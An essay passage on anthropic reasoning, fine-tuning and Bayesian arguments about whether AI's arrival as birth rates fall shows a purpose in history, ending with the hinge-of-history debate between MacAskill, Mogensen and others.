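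The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. People don't know in advance how dangerous their planet is, and the fact that they are alive is itself a clue. To see how this works, add 1,000 calmer planets to the example, on which the chance of an eruption is only one in ten. These are the numbers after a million years:

| | Calm planets | Violent planets |
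|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 900 | 500 |
| Eruption, and people survive | 10 | 50 |
| All planets with people | 910 | 550 |

Now suppose you find no ash on your planet and wonder whether the planet is calm or violent. If you take your survival for granted, the missing ash is very weak evidence, because 99% of survivors on calm planets find none and so do 91% of survivors on violent ones. But calm planets also have more survivors, and if you count that too, the odds that you are on a calm planet are 900 to 500, or 1.8 to 1.

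Thomas compares people in this position with a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian would have seen even a fatal eruption, so selection can't distort her view. She would expect a clean record 90% of the time on a calm planet and 50% of the time on a violent one, which again gives odds of 1.8 to 1. Thomas concludes that the two effects cancel out, and that a long enough record is a good guide to the true rate even when some disasters would have left no one to keep it.

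This depends on treating one's own existence as evidence, which not everybody accepts. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that the shadow returns if people compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of their planets' histories. The essay rejects that choice of reference class as arbitrary, and uses a bet to show why survival is informative. You have two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and live. You then have to play again, with either the same gun or the other one. Players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, and players who switch do so about one time in 1,000. Someone who thinks that survival carries no information would have no reason to prefer either gun.

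I think the bet refutes the strongest version of the shadow, though some writers still accept a weaker one. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Alexey Turchin thinks that survivorship may hide much natural danger, but that in most plausible cases the Earth would still remain habitable for millions of years.

This matters for the timing argument because survival supports a duller explanation than either luck or providence, that the crises were not very deadly. If another 1,000 civilisations faced five crises that each carried only a 10% risk of extinction, about 590 would survive all five, compared with 31 of the first 1,000. A survivor who can't tell which kind of crises it faced, and who initially thought both kinds equally likely, should therefore think the mild kind about 19 times as likely as the deadly kind. Humanity's own record also suggests a low risk. Our species is about 200,000 years old.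 If natural disasters had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the probability of lasting this long would be about one in a million.

### The firing squad

The best-known objection to explaining things by selection comes from the Canadian philosopher John Leslie. He imagines a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds himself still alive after all the marksmen fire. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. It would be strange for him to conclude that his survival needs no explanation just because he would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit him.

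Leslie was writing about physics. Many physicists think that life would be impossible if certain constants of nature had been slightly different, and some people take this as evidence of a designer. One reply is that we could not have observed any other kind of universe. The philosopher Elliott Sober defended this reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*. He treats our existence as something we already know. Given that we exist, the constants are certain to allow life with or without a designer, so the fact that they do is not evidence for or against one.

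Sober's reasoning implies that the prisoner has no grounds to suspect anything, and most critics think this shows a mistake in it. Jonathan Weisberg argues that Sober includes too much in the background information. On his view, the selection effect is only the conditional fact that *if* the prisoner observes anything, he is alive. That leaves open whether he would survive, so his survival can still be informative. Matthew Kotzen likewise treats facts about how we came to make an observation as part of the evidence to explain. Others still defend the anthropic reply. *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends it on the ground that people should reason from their own first-person perspective, and rejects the idea of an observation selection effect altogether.

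Leslie's objection is stronger for history than for physics because humanity existed before each of its crises and could form expectations about the outcome. Nobody existed before the constants of nature took their values, so it is hard to say who could have expected them to be different. The prisoner was alive before the shots and had good reason to expect death. Similarly, Crookes could put a probability on famine in 1898, and it makes sense to ask why the famine didn't happen. Selection explains why none of the 31 surviving civilisations remembers a failure, but it doesn't explain why any particular one survived.

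So the defender of the timing argument is right that "we wouldn't be here otherwise" is an incomplete answer. But the prisoner's survival has several possible explanations. The marksmen may have taken a bribe, had blanks in their rifles, or been very bad shots. A commenter on the LessWrong essay adds that God may have deflected the bullets, and recalls Pope John Paul II's belief that "a mother's hand" guided the bullet that wounded him in 1981. The prisoner suspects a plot mainly because he knows a lot about what influences soldiers, such as orders, friends and debts, whereas nobody knows anything comparable about the motives of whoever might be arranging history.

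The prisoner's escape is also far less likely than most escapes in history. If ten marksmen each miss one time in 100, the chance that they all miss by accident is one in 100 billion billion. The chance of getting through five crises, each with an even chance of survival, is one in 32. That is slightly higher than the one in 36 chance of rolling a double six, which nobody would treat as a sign of loaded dice if it happened once.

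### Fatal crises and survivable ones

How much selection can explain depends on what happens to civilisations that don't get a remedy. In the example of the 1,000 civilisations, they always died. Suppose instead that a civilisation without a remedy has a 90% chance of surviving each crisis, poorer and smaller but with its libraries intact. About 774 of the 1,000 then survive all five crises, but only 31 of those, or 4%, remember a timely remedy every time. The rest remember at least one crisis without a remedy. On average, survivors remember a remedy in about 53% of their crises, close to the true rate of 50%.

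Selection is therefore a strong explanation for why certain disasters are absent from our past. The fact that an asteroid has never wiped out humanity is not evidence of protection, because no human could have observed anything else. An all-out nuclear war during the Cold War is an intermediate case, since it might have left many survivors in some countries and very few in others.

Famines are much more survivable. If Haber had failed and Crookes had been right, many people would have died, but hundreds of millions would have lived to read about it, as people in Ireland did after the famine that began in 1845. People may still prefer to tell stories that end well, which distorts what they remember, but that kind of selection is easier to correct because anyone can look up the failures.

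A falling population is even easier to survive. Japan's is already shrinking, and plenty of people are still there to write about it. Even a severe decline would produce only a mild selection effect. If AI came in time to keep the population at ten billion in half of all worlds, and the population fell to five billion in the other half, two-thirds of all people would live in worlds where AI had come in time, compared with half if the populations were equal. This effect would apply only after the decline had happened. In the 2020s, about as many people are alive to remark on the timing of AI as there would have been without it.

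The dangers of AI itself are different because AI could kill everyone, leaving nobody to question its timing. If humanity survives, historians in the next century may count the 2020s as one more narrow escape, but they will need to remember that no historian could have recorded human extinction.

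## How far the timing could support a purpose

Ordinary causes can produce a match between AI and human need, but a purpose might still explain the match better. The most developed argument of this form comes from cosmology. Some philosophers take the fact that the constants of physics suit life so well as evidence that the universe has a purpose, and a defender of the timing argument can reason the same way.

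### The model from cosmology

In *Purposeful universe*, the philosopher Philip Goff starts from the cosmological constant, which measures the force behind the accelerating expansion of the universe. If the constant were a little larger, matter would have flown apart too fast for any two particles to meet, and no stars or planets would have formed. If it were negative, the universe would have collapsed within a split second. Goff puts the odds of getting life-friendly constants by chance at less than 1 in 10¹³⁶. He concludes that the constants have their values because those values are right for life, and calls this directedness "cosmic purpose".

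Improbability alone would not justify that conclusion. Goff's own birth depended on a very long chain of accidents, and he doesn't think the universe was meant to produce him. He uses a lottery to explain the difference. If Jo Bloggs wins, nobody suspects anything, because Jo is noteworthy only for having won. If the partner of the man who runs the lottery wins, people suspect a fix, because the partner stood out before the draw. Goff thinks life stands out in the same way, since a universe with people in it is far better than one containing only hydrogen, whichever of the two comes about.

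The same reasoning gives the purpose hypothesis its strongest form. Suppose that something in reality favours valuable outcomes. A world in which capable machines arrive as workers run short is better than one in which they arrive a century too late, whether or not anyone notices. If such a match is also improbable by chance, whatever favours value explains it better than luck does. This version doesn't need a God who plans every event. Goff takes seriously Thomas Nagel's suggestion that some laws of nature have goals built into them without any mind behind them, though in the essay he prefers the idea that the universe is a conscious mind.

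However, the value at stake is smaller and less certain than in cosmology, where the alternatives are a universe with people and one with only hydrogen. Here the alternatives are AI in the 2020s and AI in, say, the 2060s, and many people who fear AI would prefer the later date.

### Whether its defenders apply it to history

Goff comes closest to discussing history in the last chapter of his book *Why?* (2023), which Knight-Jadczyk (2024) quotes at length in a hostile series of blog posts also titled *Why?*. Goff describes the emergence of life, and later of intelligent agents, as progress towards a cosmic purpose that is still unfolding. He also suggests that matter may have the potential for some higher form of existence, which a reader could take to mean AI. But he advises people to hasten the next stage by making the world as good as possible. That would be odd advice if help were going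 to arrive at a set time whatever people did.

Goff's theory also leaves almost no way for a purpose to determine when AI arrives. In the passages Knight-Jadczyk quotes, the universe chooses a life-friendly state in its first instant and looks mechanical afterwards because it has few options left. A decade is less than a billionth of the universe's age, so choosing constants that would bring AI in the 2020s instead of the 1970s would take a precision that his argument about life doesn't need.

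He now favours a good God of limited abilities, according to Mind Matters' *Panpsychist Philosopher Espouses “Heretical” Form of Christianity* (2025). This God would have liked to make intelligent life instantly but could only create a universe that would eventually evolve it. If God needed more than 13 billion years to produce people, it seems unlikely that he could make an invention arrive in a particular decade.

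Goff told an interviewer in the John Templeton Foundation's *Why?* that for a couple of hundred years there was no evidence for cosmic purpose, until physicists discovered fine-tuning. Synthetic fertiliser, antibiotics and short wheat were all developed in that period, so he evidently doesn't count timely inventions as evidence. His Aeon essay ends by admitting that cosmic purpose guarantees nothing and that humanity will perhaps more likely than not fail to deal with climate change.

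John Leslie, who devised the firing squad analogy, is more pessimistic still. His 1979 book *Value and Existence* defended the theory that the cosmos might exist because of an ethical requirement, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *John Leslie, M.Litt. (Oxford), F.R.S.C*. Yet in *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) gave humanity little more than an even chance of surviving the next 500 years, having raised his estimate of the risk from 5% to 40%.

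G. W. F. Hegel, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, found a purpose in world events, which he thought showed a universal spirit striving to realise itself. Most philosophers now distrust any grand story about history, according to the Blog of the APA's *Would Our Lives Be More Meaningful if the Universe Had a Purpose* (2024). The post describes Nagel and Goff as part of a Hegelian comeback, but they want to explain why conscious, rational creatures exist. Anyone who uses their argument to explain the date of an invention must also show that the purpose shapes what happens in particular decades, and their work offers little support for that claim.

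### The same event on both sides

People who calculate how strongly the timing supports a purpose often compare the probabilities of two different events. Suppose ordinary causes were equally likely to produce AI in any of the 200 years from 1900 to 2099, and people badly needed it in 20 of those years, including 2022. A defender might reason that a purpose would have a probability of 1 of producing AI in a year when people needed it, while ordinary causes had only a 1 in 200 chance of producing it in 2022. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a Bayes factor of 200, which raises prior odds of 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17%.

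But the 1 is the probability that AI comes in *some* year of need, and the 1 in 200 is the probability that it comes in 2022. Ordinary causes had a 20 in 200 chance of producing AI in some year of need, so the factor is 1 / 0.1 = 10. The factor is the same if both probabilities are for 2022. If there was a purpose that any of the 20 years would have served equally well, AI had a 1 in 20 chance of coming in 2022, and 1/20 divided by 1/200 is 10.

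The probability of 1 is suspicious too, because it comes from defining the purpose hypothesis as the claim that something arranged for AI to arrive when it did. Anyone can make an observation certain by writing it into the explanation. Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, makes this objection to the claim that a designer made the eye and intended it to have exactly the features it has. A biologist can reply that natural selection gave the eye exactly those features, which makes them equally certain. Likewise, a believer in ordinary causes can propose that economics and chance produced AI in 2022. Both explanations then make the date certain, so the Bayes factor is 1.

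A real test has to start from a broader claim, that some purpose is at work in history, and ask how probable timely AI would be if that were true. Suppose there is a 1 in 9 chance that such a purpose would make sure of it, and that otherwise the date is left to ordinary causes. The probability of timely AI is then

1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 0.1 = 0.2

The Bayes factor is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and the odds on a purpose move from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 500.

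Choosing the more specific purpose does not improve this result. If only one-ninth of the purposes worth considering would ensure timely AI, the specific hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 9,000. The evidence raises those odds tenfold, to 10 to 9,000, while the other purposes stay at 8 to 9,000. The total is 18 to 9,000, or 1 to 500 again.

More generally, let *q* be the chance of timely AI under ordinary causes, and *c* the chance that a purpose would make sure of it. Then

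Bayes factor = 1 − *c* + *c*/*q*

| Chance that a purpose would ensure timely AI (*c*) | *q* = 50% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 in 9 | 1.1 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.99 |

The factor can never exceed 1/*q*, even if a purpose was certain to bring AI on time. The earlier illustrations, which allowed for a shared cause in industrial growth and for a generous idea of need, put *q* between 19% and 50%, which limits the factor to between 2 and 5. William MacAskill (2020) notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that a randomised trial that only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The timing would reach 100 only in the corner of the table where a purpose was certain to bring AI on time and chance was very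 unlikely to. Even then, a sceptic who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 for a purpose would end with odds of 1 to 10.

### What would a purpose have wanted?

The 1 in 9 is invented, and Sober's main objection to design arguments is that nobody knows what number should replace it. He argues that evidence is always a matter of comparing hypotheses. Suppose you draw a white ball from one of two urns without knowing which urn it is. In one urn 2% of the balls are white, and in the other 0.0001%. A white ball was improbable either way, but it favours the first urn by 20,000 to 1. So showing that something was very unlikely under chance gives no evidence against chance until someone works out how likely it was under the alternative.

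With a mousetrap this is easy, because we know that people want to kill mice and can bend wire. For an unknown designer, we would have to list the possible designers, with all their possible goals and abilities, and average over them. Sober thinks nobody can do this even roughly. He also rules out inventing goals to suit the case, because information about the designer must be independent of the thing being explained.

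The date of AI raises the same difficulty, because only some possible purposes make timely AI more probable. A being that wanted to relieve suffering could have sent AI before the plague of 1347, and a kind and capable helper would usually come early rather than just in time. A being that valued human effort might never have sent AI at all. A malicious one might also have chosen the 2020s, when a shortage of workers would make people quickest to hand their affairs over to machines. If humanity lives in a computer simulation, the purpose might be whatever the programmer wanted to watch.

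Some purposes would make timely AI less probable. Suppose *q*, the probability of timely AI under ordinary causes, is 50%, and that a purpose has a 10% chance of ensuring timely AI, a 20% chance of ensuring that AI comes at some other time, and a 70% chance of not interfering. The probability of timely AI is then 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is lower than *q*. The Bayes factor is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, so the timing is slight evidence against a purpose.

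In cosmology there is a good reply to Sober. Life is so valuable that a designer who cared about value at all would quite probably want it. Even if the chance that a cosmic purpose would aim at life is only one in a million, the Bayes factor is still at least 10¹³⁰ on Goff's figure for chance. (Critics doubt that figure, since nobody knows what range of values the constants could have taken.) For AI, the same one in a million chance, with *q* at 10%, gives a factor of 1.000009. The argument needs an enormous improbability to make up for our ignorance of what a purpose would aim at, and the date of AI is not that improbable.

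### How many coincidences would have counted

Even a *q* of 10% may be too low, because it assumes that someone was watching for this particular match. In 1989 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller published a study of coincidences, which Richard Carrier quotes at length on his blog. They attributed most surprising coincidences to hidden causes, the psychology of noticing and remembering, the number of outcomes that would have counted as a match, and the large number of events in the world. For anyone who thinks that AI and falling births are unrelated, industrial growth is such a hidden cause.

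Diaconis and Mosteller's third item includes what they call the cost of "close", meaning that coincidences become more likely when near matches count. In a group of 23 people, there is a slightly better than even chance that two share a birthday. If birthdays within a day of each other count as a match, 14 people are enough, and if birthdays within a week count, seven are. Their own example is Julius Caesar, who described a victory as revenge for the death of his father-in-law's grandfather in battle 50 years earlier. If relatives that distant and deaths that old count, a Roman general could find someone to avenge almost anywhere.

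They call the fourth item the law of truly large numbers. If something happens to one person in a million each day, it happens to about 250 people a day in a population of 250 million, and to nearly 100,000 a year. The law applies to history somewhat differently, because history has happened only once but contains many inventions and many troubles. Ten major technologies and ten major troubles of the past century make 100 pairs. If each pair has a 5% chance of matching closely in time, five pairs will match on average. If the pairs are also independent, the chance of at least one match is 99.4%. Even if a purpose were certain to arrange a match, finding at least one would therefore multiply the odds of a purpose by only 1.006.

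A defender can reasonably object that AI isn't an ordinary technology, and that a match involving the shipping container, for example, would have impressed nobody. Dropping the other nine technologies leaves ten pairs and a 40% chance of at least one match, which raises the ceiling to 2.5. Goff's lottery helps explain why the ceiling isn't higher. A win for the boss's partner is suspicious because the boss has only one partner. If the boss's relatives held 40% of the tickets, a win for one of them would be unremarkable.

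### Dice, cards and surprise

Many people will still feel that such a striking moment must have an explanation. Whether that feeling is evidence depends on what makes an event call for explanation. Baras (2018), in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*, begins with two dice, each rolled ten times. One lands 1642346124, and the other lands 5555555555. A fair die has the same chance of producing each sequence, about 1 in 60 million, but only the fives make people want to examine the die.

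In his 1982 book *Probability and Evidence*, the philosopher Paul Horwich proposed that an improbable event is surprising only if it casts doubt on what people had assumed about the circumstances. It does so because a different account of the circumstances, which may have seemed unlikely at first but not wildly so, would make the event highly probable. Loaded dice exist, and a loaded die would explain the fives, but nobody makes dice that favour the sequence 1642346124.

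MacAskill, who cites Horwich, makes the same point with a pack of cards. Any particular order of 52 cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸ after a good shuffle, yet people deal such orders all the time and rightly believe what they see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit, MacAskill calls the deal "fishy" as well as unlikely, and the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled them. This holds even if you had put the chance of an unshuffled pack at only one in a million, because an unshuffled pack could easily be in perfect order and one in a million is far greater than 1 in 10⁶⁸.

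To show that the date of AI's arrival is suspicious, a defender of purpose needs a rival account that was reasonably plausible beforehand and makes the date probable. A vague purpose may be plausible, but it doesn't make the 2020s probable. A purpose that specifically required AI to arrive when births fell to replacement level would make the date probable, but nobody had a reason to believe in it before the date was known. Baras gives a similar example, in which a die lands 613251436253 and someone suggests that a demon with a special fondness for that sequence controlled it. The demon would explain the result perfectly, but the suggestion gives us no reason to doubt that the rolls were random.

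David Harker, in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012), argues that Horwich's account misses important features of surprise. As Baras explains the objection, ten fives in a row from a die you *know* to be fair would still be astonishing, perhaps more so, even though no rival explanation is left. Baras replies that this is surprise as a feeling. Someone who is sure the die is fair should be amazed but still conclude that the fives were luck. Someone can likewise be amazed at living through the arrival of AI without having any reason to think that somebody arranged it.

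Baras's own objection is that Horwich's account makes the idea of "calling for explanation" redundant. If only reasonably plausible rivals count, Bayes' rule already raises their probability when they predict the event well, and strikingness adds nothing. He thinks philosophers may need a better account, or may have to give up the idea that striking facts call for explanation in a special way. Until someone finds a better account, a defender of the timing argument has no good reason to add weight for strikingness on top of the Bayes factor.

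### Small evidence and the misses

One could fairly reply that even a factor of 2 is some evidence for a purpose, and that small amounts of evidence add up. Ten independent coincidences with a factor of 2 each would give a combined factor of 1,024, enough to raise odds of 1 to 1,000 to about even. A believer might hope to find such coincidences elsewhere in history, starting with Haber's ammonia and Borlaug's wheat.

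But the count also has to include the misses, when no remedy came in time. If a timely remedy has a probability of 0.2 under a purpose and 0.1 under ordinary causes, a miss has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, which gives a factor of about 0.89. At that rate, six misses cancel one hit. AI, ammonia and short wheat together have a factor of 8, which 18 misses would cancel. Medicine alone supplies six misses: smallpox, plague, tuberculosis, malaria, leprosy and cholera each killed people for generations before anyone had an effective remedy. Societies that died out may have suffered others that nobody recorded.

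A defender could answer that medieval plagues don't count because the purpose works only through modern science, or concerns only AI. That may be so, but each condition makes the purpose narrower and therefore less probable to begin with, and the defender would be adding the conditions after seeing which cases fit.

### Predictions that would earn more

Predicting an event beforehand avoids most of these problems. Nautilus' *Chasing Coincidences* describes a chance discovery in Chicago that a man named Scott knew the writer's wife. Finding some such link is fairly common over a lifetime of meeting people. This one would have been extremely improbable only if the writer had gone to Chicago expecting Scott to know her.

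Suppose someone in 1950 had deduced from a theory of cosmic purpose that thinking machines would arrive in the same decade as world fertility fell to replacement level. In the earlier illustration, where each event was equally likely to come in any of 25 decades, there is a 4% chance that both come in the same one. A correct forecast could therefore have multiplied the odds of such a purpose by up to 25, because nobody could have picked the fall in fertility to suit the date AI arrived. Two more independent successes of the same quality could have raised the combined factor to more than 15,000.

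To support a purpose, though, the forecast would have to be based on that purpose rather than on ordinary knowledge. Crookes correctly predicted that chemists would find a solution, but he based this on what he knew about nitrogen, so his success is evidence for his chemistry rather than for a purpose in history.

Defenders can still make predictions about AI. Someone who thinks it came to replace missing workers could predict that by a given year, such as 2040, output per person in the countries with the fewest births will have grown faster than economists expect, and say by how much. If economists expect the same growth, a correct prediction wouldn't be evidence of a purpose. The defender would also have to say what result would count as a failure. A purpose like Delio's, which may come to nothing if people choose badly, fits either outcome, so neither is evidence for it.

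Somebody would also have to keep a record of the other forecasters. Diaconis and Mosteller point out that repeated forecasts of the same event make an eventual success more likely, and that people forget the failures. If 25 people in 1950 had each named a different decade for the arrival of thinking machines, and the machines came in one of those decades, one person would have been right without knowing of any purpose.

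## How likely anyone is to live at the most important time

Someone who sees no purpose in the date of AI's arrival can still think that the present is the most important time ever. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher who died in 2017, came to believe something close to this. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He argued that science was giving people new powers faster than ever, and that if they used these powers wisely for a few centuries, they would survive their "most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy. He went further in a 2015 talk at Oxford, saying that if humans are the only intelligent beings in the observable universe, which he thought fairly likely, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because only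 we could found a civilisation that lasts for billions of years, and we could also put an end to it.

As MacAskill points out, Parfit hardly argued for the claim that we live at the most important time. Many people's first response is that this would be too much of a coincidence, since they could have lived at so many other times. That response is about the prior probability of living at the most important time, and estimates of the right prior differ by a factor of many trillions.

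### Years, people or progress

The simplest way to set the prior is to count years. The essayist Freddie deBoer does this in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* to rebuke writers such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to transform the world soon. DeBoer takes our species to be about 250,000 years old, supposes that it will last another 50,000, and allows Harari a life of 100 years. That life covers 1/3,000 of the total, or 0.033%. DeBoer mistakenly gives 0.33%, so his assumptions support him ten times more strongly than he thought. He concludes that people should be extremely sceptical of anyone who claims to live at a special moment, just as astronomers assume that the Earth has no special place in the universe.

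The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, corrects the calculation and then argues that years are usually the wrong thing to count. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether a warning of American missiles was real. That was 41 years before Alexander wrote. The chance of the worst near miss being so recent would be about 1 in 7,300 if near misses were spread evenly across humanity's 300,000 years, but they aren't, because nobody had missiles for almost all of that time.

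Alexander therefore argues that the odds of living through an event depend on whether such events are spread over time, people or technological progress. Asteroid strikes are spread over time, regardless of who is alive, so deBoer's method is right for them. Great playwrights are spread over people, and about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. Inventions and the disasters they make possible are spread over technological progress, which is harder to measure, so Alexander tries several measures, using deBoer's lifetime as the example.

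| What the event is spread over | Share in one modern lifetime | How the share is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.033% | 100 years out of 300,000 |
| People | 7% | People alive now, out of all who have ever lived |
| World output, in dollars | 67% | Output rose from $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion |
| World output, in proportion | 20% | The same tripling, as a share of all past growth on a logarithmic scale |
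| Productivity, in proportion | 15% | Alexander's rough reading of a paper on productivity growth |

Alexander prefers the proportional measures, on which every doubling counts equally. Farming may have raised a harvest from 10 bushels to 100, and a new tractor might raise one from 10,000 to 10,100. The tractor adds slightly more grain, but nobody would call it the greater advance. His best guess is that the most exciting technological advance in history so far had a 15% chance of falling in a given modern lifetime. The economist Robin Hanson defines a "singularity" as an economic change on the scale of the farming or industrial revolution. There have been two, so Alexander doubles the 15% and gets about a 30% chance of seeing another.

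Two events give little basis for estimating a rate, and the logarithmic figures also depend on where history starts. In the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, one reader estimates that human output has grown by seven to eight orders of magnitude since our species began. A tripling is about half an order of magnitude, so by that estimate a modern lifetime contains 6% or 7% of all progress. Doubling that gives about 13%, less than half of Alexander's answer.

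A larger problem is that all the percentages except deBoer's are shares of the past, whereas the hinge of history hypothesis compares the present with the future as well. Alexander notices this when he discusses the end of the world. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all the people who had ever lived would have been alive to see it, so being one of them would not be very surprising. But it might end millions of years from now, after trillions of people have lived, and he doesn't know how to turn the 7% into a probability that it will end soon. This doesn't worry him much, because evidence can quickly outweigh a prior. The prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05%, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should immediately disregard that prior.

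### One in a million trillion

MacAskill does include the future in his comparison. He measures the influence of a time by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort directly, rather than investing it. He uses this measure because he wants to know whether people who care about the distant future should give now or save. Saving could greatly increase what they have to give, since money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. This question is also why he asks about people alive today, while Parfit spoke of the next few centuries. He tests the claim that, of the astronomical number of people who will ever live, we are among the very most influential.

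His prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, the rule that a person should reason as if they were a random member of their reference class of observers. If the class has *n* people, the prior probability of being among the top *m* in any respect is *m*/*n*. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot with no evidence of how funny they are should put their chance of being one of the 100 funniest people there at 100 in 5.4 million, or 1 in 54,000.

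To apply this to history MacAskill needs the number of people still to come. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which is ten million centuries. With only a billion people in each century, that makes ten thousand trillion people. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars. If people settle 0.1% of them, each with as many inhabitants as the Earth will have had, there will be a trillion trillion people in all. The probability of being among the million most influential is then

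1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 = 1 in a million trillion

which is about the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times running. If only 100 trillion people are still to come, the probability is 1 in 100 million, and it would take a Bayes factor of roughly ten million to raise that to 1 in 10.

Part of this improbability comes from asking about one particular person. The chance that the most influential person is one of the eight billion now alive is eight billion out of a trillion trillion, or 1 in 125 trillion. That is still tiny, but it is 8,000 times the chance that a particular person is among the million most influential.

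Exactly a million people will be among the million most influential, whoever they turn out to be. Such numbers therefore don't support a believer in a purpose who says that nobody could occupy so unlikely a position by luck. Likewise, nobody suspects Jo Bloggs, the lottery winner in Goff's example, of rigging the draw. The small prior does give you a reason to doubt that you are among the million.

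### An average taken the wrong way round

Nobody knows how many people are still to come, and MacAskill's first attempt to allow for this went wrong. In the 2019 post he supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which is ten billion centuries. That gives an expected future of at least a million centuries, so he took one in a million as the prior for this century being the most influential. William Kiely, a commenter, pointed out that the same reasoning would give one in a million to each of the ten billion possible centuries. Those probabilities add up to 10,000, but the total cannot be more than 1.

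One of Kiely's examples has only two outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilisation ends this century and a 90% chance that it lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The expected number of centuries is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900.1

and MacAskill's method gives a prior of 1/900.1, or 0.11%. But if civilisation ends this century, this century is certain to be the most influential of those that remain, because there are no others. If civilisation lasts 1,000 centuries, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The right prior is therefore

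0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000 = 0.1009

or 10.09%, about 90 times as high. No method can sensibly give less than 10%, since that is the chance that there will be no later century to compete.

The philosopher Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, gives the general form. Let *N* be the number of people from now on, counted in millions. The self-sampling assumption gives a probability only once *N* is fixed. If *N* is *n*, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/*n*. To get the overall prior, one multiplies each 1/*n* by the probability of that *n* and adds up the results:

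P(among the top million) = Σ P(*N* = *n*) × 1/*n* = E(1/*N*)

Here E stands for the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The shortcut of averaging the population first and then dividing gives 1/E(*N*) instead of E(1/*N*). The two are close when all the likely values of *N* are similar. They differ greatly when a very short future and a very long one both have a decent chance, because the short future dominates the average of 1/*N* and the long one dominates the average of *N*. This is the case for anyone who agrees with Parfit that humanity may either die out soon or fill the galaxy.

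Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. In that case *N* is 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. That is 13 trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion, and the other 90% of cases can only add to it.

These figures leave out the at least 100 billion people who have already lived. If they also count as candidates for the top million, the 10% case contributes only about 1 in 1.1 million. Mogensen sets the past aside, partly because nobody can send money to it and partly because MacAskill thinks people today have more influence than any earlier generation. But the hinge of history hypothesis covers the past too, so a test of it should use the lower number, which is still nearly a trillion times as high as MacAskill's.

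But the correction supports a rather trivial kind of importance, because almost all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from the possibility that we are the last people. The last people would rank high among those still to live only because nobody came after them.

### A vast future as a condition

MacAskill accepted the arithmetic, telling Kiely that he should have used the harmonic mean, which gives small populations their proper weight. He then argued instead that people who care about the long run should assume a huge future and set their prior within it, because being the most influential person in a small world matters much less than being the most influential in a huge one. In March 2020 he edited the post to say that the prior is 1/*n* if civilisation lasts *n* centuries. His paper of that year makes the vast future part of the claim itself. Once the population is fixed in this way, there is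 no need to average, and Mogensen's formula gives the same answer as MacAskill's.

Mogensen objects that this changes the subject. Parfit called the present a hinge because he thought humanity's survival was in doubt. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity would last for a very long time, and preventing its extinction this century would not be urgent.

MacAskill fairly replies that Parfit's view has consequences for the good outcome too. Parfit would surely have agreed that *if* humanity gets through the next few centuries, people alive today will turn out to have been among the most influential ever. Someone who is sure of that and gives humanity an even chance of getting through must give a 50% probability to a vast future combined with our great influence over it. The self-sampling assumption gives that combination a probability of half of one in a million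 trillion. Mogensen's correction doesn't narrow this gap, because it adds only cases in which the future is short.

The two philosophers are therefore right about different claims. It is not wildly improbable that we are among the most influential people still to come, but if the self-sampling assumption is the right place to start, it is wildly improbable both that we are and that a trillion trillion others will follow. The remaining dispute is over which claim should guide decisions. MacAskill thinks the second should, because nearly all the value lies in the vast futures. Kiely replied that a world which ends early can matter just as much to an altruist, since the people in it may have had the power to give it a vast future and failed to use it. I think Kiely is right, because we would underestimate the risk of an early end if we looked only at futures in which humanity survives.

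### Firsts and mosts

All of these calculations treat early and late people alike. In a comment on the 2019 post, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a good prior should favour early times. Some decisive events can happen only once, such as extinction or what MacAskill calls value lock-in, when somebody gains the power to fix the values that civilisation will follow from then on. An early event of this kind prevents any later one. If the chance of such an event is 10% in every century that begins before one has happened, the probability that it comes in the first century is 10%, in the second 9% and in the third 8.1%, and it keeps falling.

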